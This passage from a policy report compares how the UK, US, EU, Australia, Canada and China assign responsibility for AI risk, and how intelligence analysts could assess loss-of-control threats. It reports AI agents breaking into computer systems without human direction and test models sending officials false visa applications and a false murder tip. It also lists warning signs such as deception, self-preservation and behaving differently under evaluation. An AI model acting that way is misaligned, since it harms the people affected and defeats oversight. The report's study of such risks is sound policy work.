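| Central AI Risk Function | DSIT | Keeps track of AI risks of every kind across government |
| NCSC | GCHQ | Helps organisations to defend their computer systems, including against attackers who use AI |
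| National Crime Agency | Answers to the Home Secretary | Pursues serious and organised criminals, including those who use AI |
| MI6 | Answers to the Foreign Secretary | Collects intelligence abroad, including on people who might use AI to build weapons |
| Existing regulators | Various | Apply existing law to AI in their own sectors |

The NCSC's chief executive said in RUSI's Annual Security Lecture that hostile states were behind 75 per cent of cyberattacks on British infrastructure. The NCSC's guidance on advanced AI is largely about getting the basics of cybersecurity right before attackers have better tools. That advice would also help against an AI agent attacking without human direction, because the same defences apply to both.

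The Central AI Risk Function is much less well known. It grew out of a promise in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation to monitor AI risks centrally. It covers the whole range of risks, from unfair decisions about welfare claims to catastrophe. AITAC covers a narrower field and uses more secret material, but both are meant to give the government an overview. Ministers do not appear to have explained which view should prevail if the two differ, even though the plan is to have a single version of the truth.

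It is also unclear who is responsible for some military uses of AI. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Lords exchange on AI legislation in which a peer asked which body would be ultimately responsible for authorising and regulating AI in autonomous weapons. The minister referred to Ministry of Defence guidance on where humans must take part in decisions, but could not recall the document's name and promised to follow up in writing.

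If an AI agent from an American company got into a British hospital group's computers without permission, the NCSC would help the hospitals remove it. AISI could study the model if the company co-operated, and the National Crime Agency could look into whether anyone had committed a crime. AITAC would tell ministers how seriously to take the incident. Britain would be better placed than Canberra was in September 2026, when officials there had trouble recognising that their incident was unusual. But none of these tasks includes making the company switch the agent off.

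### The sceptics

McCallum's remarks about biological weapons drew the most expert scrutiny. The Guardian's science editor asked specialists how close the danger was, and Constantin reports some of their answers. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, said that states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern. In her view, AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" rather than removing the need for it. Besides information, an attacker needs practical laboratory skill, materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent, all of which remain serious obstacles.

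AISI's tests partly support her. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into a cell) from start to finish. Such results become outdated quickly, though, and a model that could guide a novice through failed experiments would lower the skill barrier but not the others.

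If Lentzos is right, MI5 should worry less about lone extremists using chatbots and more about trained biologists and foreign weapons programmes, which are closer to the targets it has followed since the 1990s.

Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed AITAC as a creative initiative but thought that McCallum had paid too little attention to a more ordinary technology, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. She said he mentioned these only in passing, although they help to create the echo chambers in which young people become extremists. He also never used the word "hate", in a year when recorded hate crimes in England and Wales had risen by 7 per cent. Her criticism bears on AITAC's remit. The companies that run these algorithms presumably want their users' attention and do not intend to produce terrorists, so this harm is also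 unintended, and it is already happening.

Dominic Adler, a former Metropolitan Police detective, wrote in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026) that the speech read like the script of a spy film. His main complaint is that MI5 is not ready for the threats it already faces. McCallum's figures on plots and caseloads show how stretched the service is, and a new centre could stretch it further. The effect on its other work will depend largely on how many of AITAC's staff come from MI5's own investigative teams rather than from AISI and the other partners.

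## How other governments divide responsibility for AI risk

No British body working on AI is responsible for making a developer switch off a rogue AI agent. Other governments differ from Britain in who assesses AI threats, who tests advanced models, who receives reports when something goes wrong, and who can make a developer act.

### The American memorandum of 2024 and its replacement

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, which assigned responsibility for testing AI models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, would run classified tests of whether a model could help attackers break into computers. The Energy Department would examine nuclear and radiological risks.

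On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework listing uses of AI that Biden had forbidden to national security agencies. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

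Most of the new memorandum is about how the government should buy AI. It tells agencies to buy the best models quickly and from several suppliers, and to make sure that no company can disable a system on which soldiers depend. Only a few provisions address the dangers of AI. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the American intelligence agencies, must treat foreign AI that threatens the country's security or economy as a priority. The NSA's AI Security Center must help "willing" companies protect their models by sharing intelligence about attackers, staging mock attacks, and helping to vet staff and secure data centres.

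These jobs are familiar to intelligence agencies because they are directed at foreign rivals and thieves. The memorandum comes closest to addressing unintended harm in its definition of "AI incident response", which covers "intentional or unintentional" failures, including technical malfunctions. But the term appears nowhere else in the published text, though a classified annex may use it. The definition is also about AI systems that perform badly or lose data, so it would hardly fit an agent that performs very well while breaking into somebody else's computers.

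Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, including the director of the FBI, although it assigns the bureau no task by name. He did not address it to the commerce secretary, whose department had led testing under Biden.

### Testing with the companies' permission

Three days earlier, Trump had dealt with testing in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials were to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at attacking computers. The director of the NSA would then decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

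All of this is voluntary, and the order bars using its testing provisions to create a licence or permit for new models. A company can therefore decline the test, or take it and release the model even if the results are alarming.

The threshold also depends entirely on cyber capability. This covers one important part of loss of control, since an agent that can break into other people's systems is harder to contain. But a model that deceived its developer would not meet the threshold if its hacking ability was mediocre.

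The Commerce Department still has an institute for testing AI models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also evaluates foreign models. That September it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. Such technical findings would also be useful to intelligence analysts following Chinese technology.

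Under the June order, the NSA, an intelligence agency, now decides which AI models are covered, and Commerce is one of the departments that must be consulted. Commerce's civilian centre still tests models, as does the NSA, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, a company that sells app-building software.

The US Congress has mainly given AI tasks to the armed forces. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of systems that match people at most kinds of work. The committee's job is to advise the Pentagon on strategy, not to monitor AI developers. The Act also bars DeepSeek's products from the department's systems.

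### The intelligence director as "AI czar"

On 4 October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an order, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government. The name doesn't mean the task force deals only with machines more capable than people.

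*Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs of the force: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Under the charter, they are to plan for AI-enabled threats to society while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". They will consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

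The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer some very difficult questions. It commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three subjects, including "model control and accountability", so loss of control is officially on the American agenda. But most of the members Trump named to the council in March 2026 were technology executives and investors, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which develops advanced models. Whatever the council reports, the task force's job is to recommend better ways for agencies to use powers they already have.

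Clayton's job as Director of National Intelligence is an awkward fit with his AI role. American law calls for the Director to provide intelligence that is "objective, independent of political considerations". *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He has firm views on that policy. Riley quotes him saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejecting a coordinated slowdown of AI development.

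MI5's new centre is supposed to leave policy to ministers, but in Washington Clayton both oversees the analysts and runs the policy. An analyst who concluded that American companies were moving too fast would have to report that to Clayton, who has publicly said they mustn't slow down. The arrangement also has advantages, because Clayton can warn the president quickly and, as a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, has experience of making companies disclose things they would rather not.

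### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The task force's first case concerned an AI company's own model and involved no hack or foreign power. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October about a model it had been testing. The model had submitted one visa application in May and nineteen in August through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

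Neither incident involved a break-in, so rules on reporting cyberattacks would probably not have covered them. The harm was limited and came from an AI system giving officials false information.

The next day the task force's leaders announced that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. They called this "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". Their full statement, which Curi and colleagues print, cites no statute or regulation, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, and it mentions no penalty.

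That memorandum appears to be the accord that Trump and six companies had signed ten days earlier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called it "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

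The June directives don't provide a legal basis either. They instruct federal agencies, and their provisions on working with developers are voluntary. A president generally needs a statute to impose a new duty on private companies. The October "mandate" is best understood as a demand that AI companies have strong reasons to meet. The government is a large customer, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. The FTC, which can sue companies for deceptive practices, might also sue a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one.

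Stan writes that Michael is to build the reporting system so that the government gets early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). By November the tone had softened. Emergent reports that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. That claim comes from a software vendor's page and deserves some caution, but it fits with other coverage. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that on 12 November officials discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. At the time, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was close to expiring.

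A useful reporting system needs reports from both the victim of an attack and the developer of the AI agent that carried it out, and someone to combine them. A hospital, for example, can describe the damage but may not know that an AI agent caused it, and the developer may have a complete log of the agent's actions without knowing that they did any damage.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The office also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, so California in effect treats these incidents as hazards. The visa applications would probably not have qualified, since they injured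 nobody.

The FBI investigates when there may be a crime. In June, Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Under those laws, prosecutors must show that a person acted knowingly or meant to deceive. The task force called Anthropic's incidents "fraudulent", but a prosecutor would have to find a human who intended the fraud.

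### The distillation advisory

American agencies have acted much more confidently when the threat is a foreign rival. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" *distillation* (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

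Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026) notes that using one AI model to train another is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. Chinese officials defended the technique in July as standard practice. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one of several.

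The case for involving intelligence agencies here is therefore partly economic, and it rests more on a breach of contract than on a crime. The agencies still had a clear role, because NSPM-11 already listed "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats the NSA should help protect companies from, and there were foreign organisations to name. A month later, when the problem was an American company's own model, the White House had to rely on a new task force and a voluntary agreement.

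### Australia and Canada

ASIO's public statements on AI are about misuse. In his *Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, which looked ahead to 2030, ASIO head Mike Burgess expected AI to spread false stories and deepfakes that would erode trust in institutions. In a Lowy Institute lecture that November, he worried that it could make online radicalisation much worse. These concerns match the threats listed in ASIO's statute fairly well.

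The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. Ministers announced in November 2025 that it would test new models, share information about risks and advise regulators, but they gave it no enforcement powers. The institute, but not ASIO, took part in the review of the Medicare breach. Neither organisation appears to have published an arrangement for working with the other.

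Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators of essential services to tell the Australian Signals Directorate within twelve hours about a cyber incident with a significant impact, and within seventy-two hours about a lesser one. In a serious case the government can, as a last resort, have the directorate intervene directly on the operator's computers. These rules depend more on unauthorised access and damage than on motive, so an incident caused by an AI agent outside its developer's control could qualify. But they bind the operator whose network the agent entered, not the developer that released it. Ministers have promised an AI safety regulator that is meant to cover developers.

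CSIS likewise treats AI as both a technology to protect and a tool that adversaries use. Its public reports list AI among the fields in which foreign states try to obtain Canadian research, and in 2023 it published experts' warnings about faked video and audio in *The Evolution of Disinformation: A Deepfake Future*. Since 2024 the law has let CSIS share more information outside the federal government, so it can give a university or an AI company a fuller warning that a foreign state is interested in its work.

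The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It is part of the federal industry department and mainly funds research, through the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council. It does much less testing of unreleased models than AISI, partly because few leading developers are Canadian.

The Canadian government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, without having to show that anyone intended the harm. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Reports of cyber incidents, which come mostly from victims, go to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency.

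### The European Union

The EU has given a civilian body more authority over advanced AI than any of these countries has, but it has given the security services almost no role. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the EU can regulate AI as a product but can't tell the French or Dutch security service which threats to investigate.

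Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, applies that division in two ways. The Act does not affect member states' national security responsibilities, "regardless of the type of entity" that carries them out, so the exemption also covers a private contractor working for a security service. It also excludes AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. If the Dutch security service commissions a program to search intercepted messages, the Act doesn't cover it. If a company sells the same program to a supermarket chain as well, the Act applies to the program, because it is no longer sold exclusively for those purposes.

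Governments can't exempt a measure from EU law just by invoking national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies store customers' data for the security services. The governments argued that Article 4(2) put the rules outside EU law. The court disagreed, because the rules imposed duties on private companies. It described national security as including the prevention of activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures, or of directly threatening its population. That description defines activities by their possible effects, although the court's example was terrorism.

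For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act is clear on three of the four questions. Developers must test their models for *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

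These powers apply whether or not anyone intends harm. The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control", and the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess. Under the code, developers should submit a first report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

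Responsibility for assessing threats remains divided between EU bodies and national security services. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but its members work from technical evidence, not secret sources. If a national service learned from an agent abroad that a foreign state had tampered with a model on sale in Europe, it could warn the Commission, but the AI Act could not require it to.

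In *AI systems: develop them securely* (2023), the Dutch domestic security service, the AIVD, described ways of attacking an AI system, such as corrupting its training data or planting a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. It advised developers to check their data and suppliers, and to make sure that people could examine how a model reaches its results. The advice is meant to protect against attackers, though being able to examine a model would also help if it had learned the wrong thing without any attack.

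The AIVD, the Dutch security service, may by statute investigate people and organisations that, through "their aims or their activities", give reason for serious suspicion that they endanger the democratic order or the security of the state. Because activities alone are enough, a reckless AI developer with no hostile aim could, on paper, come within the Dutch mandate more easily than within the German one, which requires a political purpose. The AIVD does not appear to have interpreted its statute that way.

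### China and the channel to Washington

China defines national security more broadly than any of the other countries. Under its 2015 National Security Law, the term means that the state, the people's welfare and the country's development are relatively free from danger and from internal or external threats. A danger therefore counts as a security matter whoever or whatever causes it. The Communist Party's wider doctrine of security now covers about twenty fields, including AI.

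China's Ministry of State Security, which combines foreign spying with counter-espionage at home, has issued fairly conventional public warnings about AI, mainly about leaks and people who tamper with models. On its social media account, it has told officials not to put secret documents into AI tools. In August 2025 it warned about "data poisoning", the planting of false material in the text from which models learn. It cited research in which false text making up 0.01 per cent of the training data raised the share of harmful outputs by 11.2 per cent.

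The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has the stronger powers. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and officials can order a service to stop. Much of the testing checks whether a model produces forbidden political content, and officials learn less from it about whether the model would try to escape control. A safety framework that the regulator's specialists issued in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cyber incidents within hours.

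If an American AI agent got loose in China, or a Chinese one in America, neither country's institutions could solve the problem alone. The government whose systems came under attack would have to decide, possibly within hours, whether it faced an accident or a hostile operation. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). A call through that channel might persuade the other side that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so the message would be much more credible with technical records to support it.

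Neither the United States nor China appears to have named the office that will respond to the other on AI. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should remain "always under human control". Judging by American practice so far, Clayton's task force would be the obvious choice for the American side, but its charter gives it only until February to report.

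In the table, "nobody" means that no public body appears to have that task for AI specifically, though general laws on crime or consumer protection may apply.

| Government | Who assesses AI threats? | Who tests advanced models? | Who receives incident reports? | Who can make a developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign AI: the Director of National Intelligence. Loss of control: the president's science and technology council, for a single report | The NSA and the Commerce Department's centre, if the developer agrees | The Super Intelligence Force, without a statute; in California, the Office of Emergency Services | Nobody at federal level |
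| Australia | Hostile use: ASIO and the Australian Signals Directorate. Unintended harm: the AI Safety Institute | The AI Safety Institute, without powers to compel | From essential services: the Australian Signals Directorate. From developers: nobody until the planned regulator opens | Nobody until the planned regulator opens |
| Canada | Hostile use: CSIS and the signals intelligence agency. Unintended harm: nobody, beyond research | Nobody routinely; the AI Safety Institute funds research | From victims: the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. From developers: nobody | Nobody |
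| European Union | Hostile use: national services. Systemic risk: the AI Office and its scientific panel | Developers, by law; the AI Office can run its own tests | The AI Office | The European Commission |
| China | Spying and tampering: the Ministry of State Security. Other risks: the Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration oversees assessments before public release | The Cyberspace Administration and the police, for cyber incidents | The Cyberspace Administration |
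| Between the US and China | Nobody jointly | Nobody jointly | A channel announced in September 2026; offices not named | Nobody |

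## What intelligence assessment can and cannot say about AI risk

Ministers will ask whichever office assesses AI threats how likely a threat is and how far they can trust the answer. Intelligence analysts answer such questions with a method developed for studying armies, weapons programmes and terrorist groups. The method works less well on AI systems because they have a short history and their developers hold most of the evidence.

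### How an all-source assessment is made

An *all-source assessment* is a judgement that combines secret intelligence with open, technical and commercial information. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, gives one of the clearest public accounts of how British officials make these assessments, stage by stage. The government asked the committee, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to examine the intelligence after nobody could find the weapons that ministers had cited as grounds for invading Iraq.

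An intelligence assessment begins with a question, usually from a department that has a decision to make. Suppose ministers are deciding whether power companies may use an AI model from a foreign developer. They might ask whether the government of the developer's country has tampered with the model.

The agencies then collect what they can. GCHQ might intercept engineers' messages, MI6 might have a source at the developer, and AISI might test the model. They could also use the developer's own publications.

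Before anyone relies on a report, the agency that collected it has to *validate* it, which means checking the source. If an informant reports tampering, for example, MI6 has to ask whether he saw it himself or heard about it from a friend, whether he understands what he is describing, and whether he is exaggerating because MI6 pays him.

In the next stage, *analysis*, specialists with the right expertise need to fit the reports together. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert insisted that an object on a German test stand could not be a rocket, because he knew only about rockets that burned solid powder. The object was a V-2, which ran on liquid fuel. An expert on computer viruses could make the same kind of mistake about a trigger hidden in a model's weights.

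Finally, analysts weigh all the evidence and decide what it means. Reports that agree do not always confirm one another. The Butler Review gives the example of an agent who reports that a factory has started work, and a photograph that shows lorries driving around it. The photograph seems to support the agent's report, but he may have seen only the same lorries.

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) set rules for the final judgements in an intelligence assessment. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.) Analysts have to consider rival explanations and separate evidence from assumption. Each judgement needs a hypothesis, a probability in words and a time period, so that events can prove it wrong. "It is unlikely that the government will tamper with the model before 2028" would meet this requirement, but "The model may pose a risk" would be too vague.

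### The Probability Yardstick

Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people, so British analysts use a fixed scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its seven bands:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
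| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements don't rest on statistics, and a figure like "37 per cent" would look more exact than it was. The gaps between the bands also help avoid false precision. Readers who haven't seen the scale can still misread some of the terms. A "realistic possibility", for example, means almost an even chance, though many people would take it to mean something fairly improbable.

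Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Confidence is separate from probability. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who has read only two old newspapers about a foreign election might also give a candidate a 50 per cent chance of winning, but with low confidence.

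### A forecast about AI and cyberattacks

In May 2025 the NCSC applied the yardstick to AI in its report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The report draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Events have already tested some of its judgements.

The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make parts of a cyberattack more effective, and attacks more frequent and intense. McCallum's remark in October 2026 that AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders fits that judgement. But the NCSC's judgement was a safe one, because it believed attackers were already using AI in these ways and did not say how large the increase would be.

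A bolder judgement was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. In June and July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face with no human attacker directing them.

The NCSC could fairly reply that "unlikely" means a chance of 25 to 35 per cent, so events that analysts correctly call unlikely should happen about three times in ten. Nobody can tell from one case whether the probability was wrong. The meaning of "advanced" is also debatable. But the NCSC added, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop", and by the summer of 2026 that looked wrong.

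The larger problem was that the NCSC assessed only how people would use AI to break into computers, and named states, criminals and activists who might do so. None of its judgements covered an AI system breaking in without anyone ordering it to. It came closest when it warned that developers in a hurry might neglect security and that technical surprise was likely.

### What changes when the subject is an AI system

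Analysts who study terrorism can compare a new plot with many earlier ones. But no AI system has yet caused a severe and lasting loss of control, so analysts have no past cases from which to calculate how often this happens.

The incidents of 2026 provide some cases, but not a representative sample. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs. A developer that never reviewed its old runs would have nothing to report, so its record would look better than OpenAI's.

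The British government commissioned a study of AI loss of control incidents from RAND Europe, a research organisation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depended on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because users can alter them and run them privately.

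An analyst has to treat a developer much like any other source with a stake in the assessment, and ask how the company knows that its model is safe, what it left out, and who checked its claims.

The Butler Review says that from 1991 to 1998 international weapons inspectors' findings in Iraq were in many ways better than anything national intelligence agencies could obtain. After the inspectors left, information became scarce and the agencies relied on a few informants, several of whom proved unreliable. If the same holds for AI, an inspector with access to a company's records will be more useful than an informant on its staff. The law determines whether the government can insist on that access.

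Even with full access, tests mainly show what a system can do. An agent that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have it too, because different instructions might have worked or the agent might have held back. Neither result shows how the agent will behave inside a real company after weeks of unsupervised work.

Intelligence officers distinguish between secrets and mysteries. The number of missiles in a dictator's bunker is a secret, which a good enough spy could discover. How the dictator would react to an invasion is a mystery, because he may not know himself. An AI model's hacking ability is a secret, while its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is closer to a mystery.

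AI testers have one advantage over analysts who study dictators, because they can copy a model and put it through the same situation a thousand times. But repetition helps only if the test resembles real use, and Somani and colleagues warn that models may act differently when tested. Research on oversight has found that some models do change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so repeated tests could all give reassuring results that are wrong for the same reason.

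An assessment of whether a particular model would escape control would seldom deserve high confidence on the British scale, because the information is incomplete and the subject changes so quickly that a year-old judgement may be out of date.

### Signs worth watching

Analysts who can't predict an event can still decide in advance which signs would suggest it is becoming more likely. During the Cold War, they watched for troop movements and cancelled military leave. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method, known as indications and warning, to AI. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and based their proposals largely on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers.

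They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. Somani and colleagues also name deception, self-preservation and a model's ability to copy itself, but say there is no consensus on which signs give the best warning.

The table turns these into things an analyst could look for. The right-hand column is an inference from how the industry works.

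| Sign | What to look for | Who probably has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growing ability to escape control | Better results on tests of self-copying or evading safeguards | AISI and developers |
| Different behaviour under test | Conduct in real use that testers never saw | Developers and large customers |
| Concealment | False accounts of what an agent did; weakened monitoring | Developers and their staff |
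| Unauthorised access | Intrusions traced to an agent | Victims, the NCSC and developers |
| Unauthorised resources | Unexplained accounts, payments or use of computing power | Cloud companies and banks |

AISI already publishes evidence on the first sign. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. For evidence of the other signs, officials depend on someone disclosing it. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems.

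Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the system. The scale is useful for describing how far a problem has spread, but it doesn't measure probability. A minister would be wrong to read "level 3" as a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

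All seven indicators had already appeared somewhere by February 2026, which also limits their value as warnings. A good warning sign is common in dangerous models and rare in others. If nearly every advanced model sometimes deceives its users, an instance of deception does little to show which model is dangerous.

### Why a useful alarm can read as "highly unlikely"

Suppose officials monitor 10,000 AI projects, of which 1 per cent have a serious problem. Suppose also that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of the projects with the problem and in 5 per cent of the rest.

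- Of the 100 projects with the problem, 80 show the sign.
- Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also show the sign.
- Altogether 575 projects show the sign, and 80 of them have the problem.

The chance that a project showing the sign has the problem is therefore 80 ÷ 575, or about 14 per cent. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is:

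(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

On the yardstick, a 14 per cent chance is "highly unlikely". An analyst who followed the rules would therefore tell the minister that the project was highly unlikely to have a serious problem, and the minister might reasonably attend to other matters.

Ignoring the sign would be a mistake, because it raises the probability of a serious problem fourteenfold. Inspecting all 575 projects that show the sign would find 80 of the 100 serious problems, whereas inspecting 575 projects at random would find about six. If an inspection reliably prevents the harm, it is worth doing whenever the harm would cost more than about seven times as much as the inspection. A system that might disable a power grid would easily meet that test.

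The yardstick describes only probability, but a minister also needs to know how bad the problem would be and what a check would cost. A better report would say that the project was highly unlikely to have a serious problem but far more likely to have one than most projects, and that an inspection would cost little compared with the possible damage.

A second warning sign with the same accuracy would raise the probability from 14 to about 72 per cent, which counts as "likely". This assumes the signs are independent. If both came from the same faulty monitoring program, the second would add no information.

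The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which for AI nobody knows:

| Projects with a serious problem | Chance if the sign appears | Yardstick term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | Remote chance |
| 1% | 14% | Highly unlikely |
| 5% | 46% | Realistic possibility |
| 10% | 64% | Likely or probable |

Two competent analysts could agree about a warning sign and still give a minister opposite advice, because one thinks serious problems are rare and the other thinks they are fairly common. Each should tell the minister how common they assume such problems are, since that is what they disagree about.

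Officials can practise making decisions under this sort of uncertainty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis.

### Missed connections in 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had several warnings that they failed to connect. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom it had linked to al-Qaeda, had an American visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001, shortly before they helped crash an airliner into the Pentagon. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying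 schools. In August, agents in Minnesota who had not seen that warning arrested a suspicious flying student, Zacarias Moussaoui.

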